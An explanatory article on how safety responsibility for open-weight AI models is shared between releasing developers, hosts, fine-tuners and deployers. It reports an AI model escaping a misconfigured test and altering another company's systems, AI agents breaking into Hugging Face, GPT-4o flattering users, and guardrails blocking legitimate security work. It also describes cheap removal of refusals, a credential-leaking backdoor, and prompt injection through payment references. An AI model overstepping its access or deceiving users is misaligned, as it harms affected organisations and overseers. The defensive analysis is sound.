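# Who is responsible for the safety of open-weight AI models: the developer who releases them and those who build on them

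## What open-weight release is and who takes part in it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The releasing developer is the organisation that trains the model and publishes the files. Other people copy the files, change them and build products on them, usually without telling the developer. If one of those products does harm, several organisations have contributed to it, and companies, lawmakers and researchers disagree about which of them should have prevented it.

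### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it calculates an output from an input, such as a typed question. During training, a program processes a vast number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants.

A trained model is a file of weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models. The larger has about 117 billion weights and took 2.1 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, yet its file takes up about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Each file contains everything the model learned, including any tendency to decline dangerous requests.

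Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Because it adjusts weights that already work, it costs a tiny fraction of the original training. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a typical case at the rental company Airbnb. Their team needed to screen content for breaches of a company rule on transparent pricing, thousands of times a minute, with each answer due within 200 milliseconds. Small open-weight models often missed the fine distinctions in tasks like this. After fine-tuning on Airbnb's own examples, a model with about two billion parameters matched the large commercial models on this one task, at roughly 1% of their cost. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, if someone trains it on examples in which it answers requests it used to refuse.

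A hosted model stays on the provider's computers. Customers use it through a web page or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) and never receive the weights. Anthropic offers its Claude models only in this way. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, listed three things that change when a developer publishes the weights instead. People can adapt the model to purposes the developer never planned for. The developer can no longer see what they do with it and cannot take the weights back. And users can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending data to anyone. A developer may also publish a model's weights and sell access to a hosted copy.

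"Open source" is a stricter label than "open weight", though many people use it loosely for any model they can download. The Open Source Initiative's formal definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use the system for any purpose. Meta's Llama 3 came with more restrictions and fewer published components than OLMo, a model from the research institute AI2. Because of such differences, *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues for judging openness one component at a time. The missing components matter for responsibility because a company that has only the weights can change how a model behaves, but depends on the developer to disclose what the model was trained on.

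### From developer to user

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trains a family of open-weight models named Qwen. Airbnb used Qwen to build a customer-service assistant, as Semafor reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. According to a congressional investigation that Bot Mutiny summarised in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts and runs on US service providers' infrastructure.

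As the developer releasing the model, Alibaba decides what data to train it on, which requests it should refuse, what to test, what to document and on what terms to publish it. Alibaba has to make most of these decisions before it knows who will use the model.

Hosts are of two kinds. Distribution sites such as Hugging Face store weight files for others to download, and they decide which models to list or take down. Other hosts run the model on their own machines for customers, as Airbnb's US providers do, and can observe the traffic. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) note in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that this second kind of host may have much the same powers as an application developer, including the ability to monitor use.

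A modifier changes the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, and so decides which examples the model is trained on. An application builder leaves the weights unchanged and decides the assistant's standing instructions, which records it can look up and which actions it can take. Both count as downstream developers. The deployer puts the finished system into use and decides which customers it will serve, when a human takes over and when to switch it off. Airbnb fills all three roles itself. In other cases, a start-up might fine-tune the model, a software vendor might build the application and an insurer might deploy it, each knowing little about the others' work. Users decide what to ask and whether to act on the answer, and a few of them try to break the system.

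Information gets lost in both directions between the developer of an open-weight model and the people who use products built on it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2 in 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Until then, programmers using Composer 2 had no easy way of knowing whose model it was built on. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Airbnb is not a customer of Alibaba and gives no data to any Chinese company. That is reassuring about privacy, but it also means that Alibaba learns nothing about how its model fails from Airbnb's 80,000 daily interactions.

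Srikumar and colleagues show how nearly everyone in the chain can help prevent a single harm, using the example of sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. The releasing developer can screen such material out of the training data. Developers and modifiers can add content filters. Hosting sites can enforce rules against models tailored to producing it, and application builders can add detection tools and a way for users to report abuse. Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that published their work, concluded in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) that the duty to reduce risk should be spread across all these parties. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the parties differ in incentives, awareness and control, and that a task several of them could do may be left undone.

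### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A built-in safeguard is safe behaviour that the developer has trained into the weights. A system-level safeguard is protection that somebody places around the model, such as a filter, a limit on permissions, a log or a requirement for human approval.

Suppose a user asks a rental company's assistant to write a fake listing for defrauding tourists, and the model declines. That refusal is built into the model file, so every copy includes it. Suppose another user claims to be a host and asks for a guest's phone number and a €900 refund. The request isn't harmful in itself, but the right answer depends on who is asking, which the model can't learn from general training. The company has to check the user's identity, restrict which records the assistant can open, and perhaps send large refunds to staff for approval.

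Airbnb protects its customer support agent with many layers of defence, which Weiping Peng, an engineer there, outlined in the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). Before any model reads a message, a simple program strips out disguised or encoded text. Separate classifiers, which are small fine-tuned models, then check both the user's message and the assistant's draft reply for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injection (text that inserts unauthorised instructions). The system tracks repeat offenders and deletes blocked messages from the conversation history so that they cannot influence later replies. Before letting the filters block anything, Airbnb tested them silently on live traffic and found that one configuration would have stopped legitimate messages. The abstract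 does not name the underlying model, and little in the design would depend on which one it was. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

The provider of a hosted model runs many of the safeguards around it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the operator of an API can authenticate users, monitor them, limit how fast they send requests and cut them off. In 2026, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Someone who downloads a model's weight files does not get these provider-run safeguards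 with them.

When OpenAI released its own open-weight models, it warned that some developers and businesses would need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in its API and products. It published a "model card" rather than the "system card" it issues for some hosted products, saying that other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about keeping them safe.

| Safeguard | Developer hosts the model | Customer has only the weight files |
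|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present, until someone alters the weights |
| Filters on requests and replies | Developer usually runs them | Absent unless a host or downstream developer adds them |
| Account checks, rate limits, bans | Developer runs them | Absent, though a host that runs the model can add its own |
| Logs and misuse investigations | Developer can keep logs and investigate | Up to whoever runs the model |
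| Limits on records, refunds and other actions | Application builder and deployer | Application builder and deployer |

Even a company that rents a hosted model has to decide what its assistant may do with customers' money and data. Choosing an open-weight model adds to the work a deployer already has.

### Duty, blame and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things. Suppose the assistant gives a guest's home address to a stranger who has tricked it.

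In one sense, responsibility means the precautions each party should take before launch. Perhaps the releasing developer should have tested how easily such tricks work and published the results, and perhaps the deployer should have prevented the assistant from accessing addresses. These duties exist whether or not anything goes wrong.

Blame comes after harm has occurred and depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what they intended. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish reckless use, which stems from misguided or uninformed action, from deliberate misuse, such as stripping out a model's safeguards. Most people would judge the two differently even if they caused the same harm.

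Legal liability is narrower. It applies to those whom a court or regulator can punish or order to pay, and it depends on statutes, contracts and jurisdiction as well as conduct.

The three meanings of responsibility often point to different parties. An anonymous modifier who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result may deserve most of the blame, even if no court ever finds them. A law can make a company pay for damage even if the company was careful. A developer can owe the public thorough testing that no statute requires. So a developer who says that the deployer is responsible for an application may be correct about liability but still have a duty to test the model. In a fair amount of the debate over open-weight models, people switch from one meaning to another without saying so.

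### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Businesses now rely on these models for ordinary work. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies were using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Price is a large part of the appeal. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the fragment of text by which providers bill.

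It is harder to say how widespread the use has become. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, where 60% of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines. But people who use a router are often comparing models, so they may favour cheap ones more than most businesses do. Airbnb says the overwhelming majority of its AI work uses American models, as etnet reported in *華府擬強制美企披露中國AI使用情況* (2026).

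The best open-weight models remain behind the best closed ones. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. In September 2026, Mozilla put the lag of open-weight models at three to six months. The lag for Chinese models may since have grown to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on one composite index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

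In some fields, open-weight models are closer to the leading closed models. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 beat some of them at rebuilding software from scratch. The House committees were more worried about hacking. They cite an American AI company, which found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committees estimate that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

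## Why safety is said to depend on the whole system

Companies that favour open release argue that a model file does nothing until someone runs it, and that whether it then does harm depends mostly on what that person connects it to, what checks they put around it and what they use it for. On this view, the organisation that builds the product has to do much of the work of making it safe. The companies are responding to the argument that the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible if anyone can download a model that writes working exploits and remove its refusals for a few thousand dollars.

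The idea that safety depends on the whole system comes from ordinary safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers assess a self-driving car against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, and calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns the model itself, whatever people use it for, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Much of the dispute over open-weight models is about how far downstream work can make up for gaps in upstream safety.

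### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The application builder knows that context, and the releasing developer does not.
3. The application builder controls the data, the tools, the permissions and the points at which a person must approve an action.
4. So the application builder must carry much of the safety work.

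The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that safety depends on the whole system in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Their main example is a phishing email that tells someone about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment, as thousands of legitimate emails do every day. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards.

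A model's guardrails can also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to use closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable in its investigation. CBS News reported that the models' guardrails blocked its reverse engineering (working out what a program does by taking it apart) as a suspected attack, and that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A defender and an attacker can send the same request, and the text doesn't show which of them sent it.

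Context also matters when nobody intends harm. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) gives the example of hallucination, in which a model fluently states something false. This is a serious fault in a tool that summarises search results but may not matter at all in one that suggests ideas for a short story.

Steps 2 and 3 are mostly matters of fact. A bank knows who its customers are, which laws apply to it and what a mistake would cost, whereas the developer finished its work before the bank downloaded the model. The bank also makes the later decisions. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a builder connects the model to data and tools and decides whether a person must review its proposed actions. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) similarly argues that the safety of agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a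 series of actions, depends on identity checks, permissions, guardrails, logs and evaluation as well as on the model.

Step 4 follows from the others only if we also assume that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Lawyers and economists call that party the least-cost avoider, and Narayanan and Kapoor refer to the principle. The least-cost avoider isn't always the builder. Suppose a releasing developer could correct a flaw in a model for €1 million, while 10,000 builders would otherwise spend €1,000 each, or €10 million in total, on working around it. The developer would then be the least-cost avoider, even though the builders know their own products far better.

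Developers that release open-weight models have adopted the view that safety depends on the whole system. In its 2024 model card for Llama 3.1, Meta tells developers that language models are not designed to be deployed in isolation and should be part of a larger system with additional guardrails. OpenAI gave a similar warning with its gpt-oss models. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source industry body, said businesses must secure the systems they deploy whether the model is open or closed.

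Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far. Many of the defences they recommend are run by third parties rather than by the releasing developer or the builder. Against phishing, for example, they recommend email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which email providers and browser makers run. They also argue that developers morally ought to bear some of the costs of AI's bad uses, because they profit from the good ones. Their essay strongly supports step 1 but gives rather weak support to a developer who wants to make its customers responsible for safety.

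### The same model in two jobs

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model and uses it for two jobs. In the first, the model answers customers in the bank's app. It can read the bank's terms and the logged-in customer's balance and recent payments, but it can't move money. In the second, the model works as an agent for the bank's analysts. An analyst types a question in plain English, and the agent writes database commands and runs them on every customer's records.

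Suppose the model gets one request in a thousand badly wrong, and each job brings 10,000 requests a day. The assistant will mislead about ten customers a day, perhaps about an overdraft fee, and the bank will have to handle some complaints. The agent will run about ten faulty commands a day. Most will just return a wrong total, but one that overwrites records could corrupt thousands of accounts. A test of the model alone would give the same error rate for both jobs.

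The two jobs also differ in what an attacker could gain. Anyone who sends a payment can type a message in its reference field, and an attacker might type an instruction to list the bank's richest customers. If the assistant follows that instruction while summarising one customer's recent payments, it can't reveal anyone else's data because it only has that customer's, whereas the agent could reveal the list because it has access to every customer's data.

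The bank can remove most of the extra danger without changing the weights. It can give the agent a read-only database login, hide names and account numbers, and cap the number of records a query returns. If analysts need to change records, a colleague can approve each command before it runs, though a reviewer who catches nine faulty commands in ten would still miss about one a day. The developer that released the model can't do any of this, since it has no access to the bank's database and probably doesn't know that the bank uses its model.

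The model's quality still matters in both jobs. If the developer who released the model had halved its error rate, the assistant and the agent would both make half as many mistakes, and so would many products at other companies.

### What a careful builder does

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. Michael Scovetta, who works on security assurance at Microsoft, announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance accepts that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. It also warns that companies may have to supply controls that a hosted model's provider would otherwise handle.

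NVIDIA and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in the subject. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, leads a coalition of open-model developers and is set to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Microsoft rents out computing on which customers can run them. In July 2026 both signed an open letter supporting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted, so there are commercial interests on both sides. NVIDIA and Microsoft gain if customers accept that safety is largely the customers' job. But a long list of extra work does little to promote a free model, and most of the steps are standard security practice.

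The bank should first check where the model file came from and whether anyone has changed it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, recommends model signing for this. The publisher computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The bank then computes the fingerprint of its own copy and checks it against the signature. If someone has altered even one weight, the two won't match. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record an unsigned model as an open risk.

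They put this step before any testing because tests can miss deliberate tampering. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The altered model handed over a project's credentials when given a particular trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to come across it. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Signing can't expose a backdoor that the original developer put in before publication. Researchers at F5 Labs raised that worry about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers mostly don't disclose their training data. They also warned that Pickle, a common format for model files, can run hidden code when someone loads the file.

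Next the bank writes down what each system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance has a checklist of 30 risks in five groups: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Most of these groups are relevant to the customer assistant. Cybersecurity and data protection matter most for the database agent.

The bank then tests the complete system on that use. Public benchmarks can help it choose a model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft and their partners released a free set of tools, Model Risk Bench, in December 2026, and that a related index tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. The legitimate requests matter because a model could score perfectly on the harmful ones by refusing everything. But no public benchmark includes the bank's own fee schedule or database, so the bank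 has to write those tests itself. It might check how often the assistant misquotes a fee, or put hostile instructions into payment references and see what the agent does.

Filters on the model's inputs and outputs come next. Meta's Llama Guard, which Srikumar and colleagues cite as an example of safety tooling from a releasing developer, is a language model trained to classify conversations. It checks a user's message or a draft reply against a list of prohibited categories and labels it safe or unsafe. A builder can edit the list, so the bank could add a category for personalised investment advice. Like the main model, a filter of this kind cannot detect harm that lies outside the text, as the harm from phishing does.

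Limits on permissions, like those on the bank's agent, prevent some of the harm that filters miss. They work even when the model misbehaves, because an agent with a read-only login can't delete a table, whatever command it writes.

Logs help the bank find misuse that no single message would reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that investigating misuse afterwards is easier than refusing it in the moment, because a model has to judge one request at a time, whereas an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from the same account and perhaps at the attack that followed.

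The bank repeats its tests whenever it changes the model version, the standing instructions, a tool or the weights. It also prepares for incidents. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance tells companies to watch for new variants of their model, changes to the sites that distribute it, new methods of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. Retraining a model can take longer than an attacker needs to cause harm, so companies should have faster controls ready, such as a filter they can update or access they can withdraw. The bank should also be able to switch the agent off and do the work by hand.

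### How harmless training data can weaken refusals

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless examples can easily skip retesting, because it has little reason to expect that the model will now help a criminal. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested that expectation in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They used Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through an API. Both chat models normally refused harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share that received a 5, the most harmful score.

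| Model | Most harmful replies before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, and that examples in which it always does as it is told may lead it to favour helpfulness over caution. Faster, coarser adjustments to the weights generally did more damage to safety.

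Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety far more than others when used for fine-tuning. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson selected 100 ordinary-looking examples whose effect on the model most resembled that of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on those 100, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with more than 70% of the harmful requests in their test, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions, so someone checking the data would probably notice nothing wrong.

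Those experiments used older models, and their exact rates won't carry over to current ones, but the problem remains. According to Help Net Security, the October 2026 guidance warns that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A builder who tests only those tasks would miss the change.

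Lost refusals make little difference to Airbnb's small fine-tuned model, which has the narrow task of checking listings against a pricing rule, but they could be serious in a general assistant. The builder can repeat the safety tests and rely more on separate filters, which fine-tuning the main model leaves unchanged. The builder can also mix examples of refusals into the training data, which Qi and colleagues found reduced the damage without fully undoing it.

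Supporters of the system-level argument can fairly point to those filters. But the findings also expose a weakness in step 2. The bank may understand its customers well and still not know how training on a few thousand lines of customer-service text will affect its model. The developer that released the model is better placed to find out, and to publish safe training settings and tests that would reveal a problem.

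### Builders who do not want safeguards

Everything so far assumes a builder who wants a safe product. A fraudster who downloads the same model will not install Llama Guard or add human review. Nor do fraudsters need to remove the model's refusals themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of model copies with the safeguards removed, known as "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants, including hundreds of gpt-oss alone.

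Srikumar and colleagues distinguish careless builders from people who misuse models deliberately. Product safety rules can reach careless builders, who respond to guidance, customers and regulators. For deliberate misuse, the researchers look to public safety measures, such as security protocols at biology laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend defending the places where attacks arrive. An email scanner, for example, works the same way whether the sender used a modified open-weight model, a hosted one or no AI at all.

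That argument works well for phishing, because email providers have spent decades improving their scanners. Where no such defence exists, the public has to build one and pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this burden. Everyone now has to change how they judge whether a video is genuine, because any video might be artificial, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect dozens of similar adaptations.

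They also propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover people who rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting service, but not those who run one on their own hardware. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) instead argues for evaluating and controlling specific high-risk capabilities, because open distribution makes many standard security measures ineffective. If a model has such a capability before release, the developer has the first chance to evaluate and control it.

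### Abilities that are dangerous in almost any context

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their rule. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. The original version of their essay also listed sexual images of real people made without consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader objected that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has agreed. They added that many developers block all nude images anyway, and that this is a reasonable tradeoff because users lose far less when a model refuses such images than when it refuses all emails.

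That correction suggests a better test than asking whether context matters. A model that can't see the context has to treat everyone who sends the same request alike. Let *p* be the share of those requests that come from people who would do harm, *H* the harm that refusing one of them would prevent, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing an honest one. Refusing everyone is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

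In an invented example, one request in 10,000 for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster who would steal €1,000. Answering then costs ten cents per request on average, which is less than an honest user gains from a decent email, so the model should answer. If one request in 10,000 for help with making a pathogen more contagious comes from someone who could cause €1 billion of damage, the average cost is €100,000 per request, and few honest requests are worth that much. Context matters just as much in the second case, since a vaccine researcher might ask the same question, but the potential harm is much larger.

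In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that models added much to the biological danger. They argued that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They also reported, from work with a larger group, that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. That second judgement has held up poorly. The House committees reported that by September 2026 an open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, which leaves an attacker much less to do than a model that only finds vulnerabilities.

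*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes skill and careful consideration. This position fits these cases best, and it leaves the releasing developer with real work to do. With open weights, however, a trained refusal stops only people who leave it in place, so *H* in the formula shrinks to the harm that those people would have done. The developer may then do better to keep the ability out of the model, if it can.

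### Builders who lack skill or information

Open-weight models are cheap, and their users include small firms with no security team. The eight steps above require people who can write tests, read logs and respond to an attack at night. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that safety measures for a particular use take a lot of resources, especially for smaller organisations, and that such builders may not foresee every kind of misuse. Law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that self-hosted models may come without the promises many hosted providers make to cover a customer's losses from copyright claims or from harmful or discriminatory outputs.

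Free tools such as Llama Guard and Model Risk Bench make the work cheaper. A small firm can also pay a host to run the model with filters already in place, but it then gives up some of the control and privacy that made downloading the model attractive. Either way, the firm doesn't learn what was in the training data, which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, or which languages the developer left out. The developer has that information, and a builder can only guess at it by testing.

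Srikumar and colleagues worked out a division of labour with experts from industry, universities and civil society at a workshop in April 2024. They list 15 measures and name one or more primary actors for each. The table below shows how often they name each party as a primary actor.

| Party | Measures with a primary role, out of 15 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing developer | 12 | Filtering training data, testing for misuse, publishing guidance |
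| Application builder | 6 | Safety measures for the particular use, monitoring users |
| Host | 5 | Moderating the models it lists, handling incident reports |
| Modifier | 1 | Safety measures for the particular use |

The modifier has a supporting role in another seven measures. The numbers add up to more than 15 because several measures have more than one primary actor.

A count like this does not show how much work each measure takes, and some of the developer's twelve are weak once the weights are public. Srikumar and colleagues concede that developers will struggle to enforce a licence or see how people use a model on their own machines. They also include an argument that open models should be tested to a higher standard than closed ones because the developer can do so little after release. Emphasising the whole system can therefore lead to more work for the developer before release.

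A case from the summer of 2026 shows why safeguards around a model cannot easily make up for missing safety work on the model itself, or the reverse. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because Irregular, the company running the test, had misconfigured the environment. After that system-level safeguard failed, the model altered another company's internal systems, which it should never have reached. Meta then announced plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Tech Policy Press argued that open release was no reason to test the new version less rigorously. Once the weights are public, thousands of builders will set up their own environments, and some will make mistakes like Irregular's.

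## What a releasing developer can and cannot control

A developer controls an outcome if it could change that outcome by acting differently. This control can be partial. For example, training a model to refuse a request changes the outcome only for people who leave the refusal in place. The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its control when it publishes the weights.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Every request went through OpenAI's service, so the change reached every user. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that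 model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the faulty copies already downloaded would keep working.

### An inventory of controls

| Control | What the developer can do | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | | |
| Training data | Leave out text on dangerous subjects | Until someone teaches the model the missing material or supplies it at run time |
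| Safety training | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Until someone removes the refusals |
| Testing | Measure dangerous abilities, including those a modifier could bring out | Until better attacks or tools make the results out of date |
| Documentation | Describe the training, the tests and the known faults | As long as people pass it on and read it |
| Companion filters | Publish a filter alongside the model | Until whoever runs the model switches it off |
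| Release decision | Withhold the weights, delay them or limit who gets them | Until the weights are public |
| **After release** | | |
| Advice and warnings | Tell users about a fault and how to work around it | Reaches only people who look for it |
| New versions | Publish a corrected or safer model | Reaches only people who choose to switch |
| Ending downloads | Take the files off its own pages | Slows the spread, but existing copies still work |

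Nothing in the second half of the table lets a developer recall copies, see what people do with them, force anyone to update, or keep safeguards in place. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are released. A developer that also sells access to a hosted copy keeps these options for that copy only.

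A fixed version of a model can do less good than the number of people who install it suggests. Suppose a developer publishes a fix and 70% of the people running the model switch to it. If the fault is a nuisance to ordinary users, this removes about 70% of the problem, but if the fault is useful to criminals, the fix may prevent very little, because most of them will keep the old version.

Developers can find out where some copies of a model went by putting a hidden mark in the weights or studying how one model descends from another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these techniques to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are worth looking for even though a careful person can avoid leaving them. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt these techniques. Even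 if they did, a developer would usually learn about misuse only after it had happened.

So nearly everything a developer can do to protect the public from its own model, it has to do beforehand.

### Filtering the training data

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. This knowledge is hard to remove later, so a developer that wants a model to lack knowledge of a subject may do better to leave that subject out of the pretraining data.

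*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that was never taught dangerous biology would remain ignorant of it after release. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on a version without biology that might help someone make a weapon.

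The training data held hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers filtered it in two stages. First, they had a language model extract specialist terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. A simple program searched the training data for those terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which let through about 92% of the text with almost no computing. The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology and everything else. It removed documents that scored above a set threshold. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used less than 1% of the computing that training needed.

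The team also tried dropping every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed over 8% of documents in the main stage of training and over 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier only in the final stage and removed about 5% of documents there.

The team measured the models' biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of material that is harmless in itself but tends to go with more dangerous knowledge. The test can be gamed, since always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version that never shows the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version.

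The team compared the models on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, and found that filtering out one subject did not make them worse overall.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the unwanted subjects, using about 300 million tokens of text. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not teach the models these subjects either. Qi and colleagues showed that harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, but such examples are unlikely to teach it virology.

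Filtering the training data failed when the researchers supplied the missing information at run time. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with the abstract that answered it. An agent with a search tool is in much the same position, since it can look up information that was removed from its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the answer without the model, so the model may not add much. That argument is fair when the danger comes from a single fact, but weaker when the model can read a hundred papers and work out how they fit together, which a person without training can't easily do.

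Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers apply after pretraining, did help against supplied information. It disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects and leaves its processing of other subjects intact. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood the attack when the researchers combined further training with supplied information.

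They also tried teaching the models falsehoods by having another model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixing the results into the last stage of training. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

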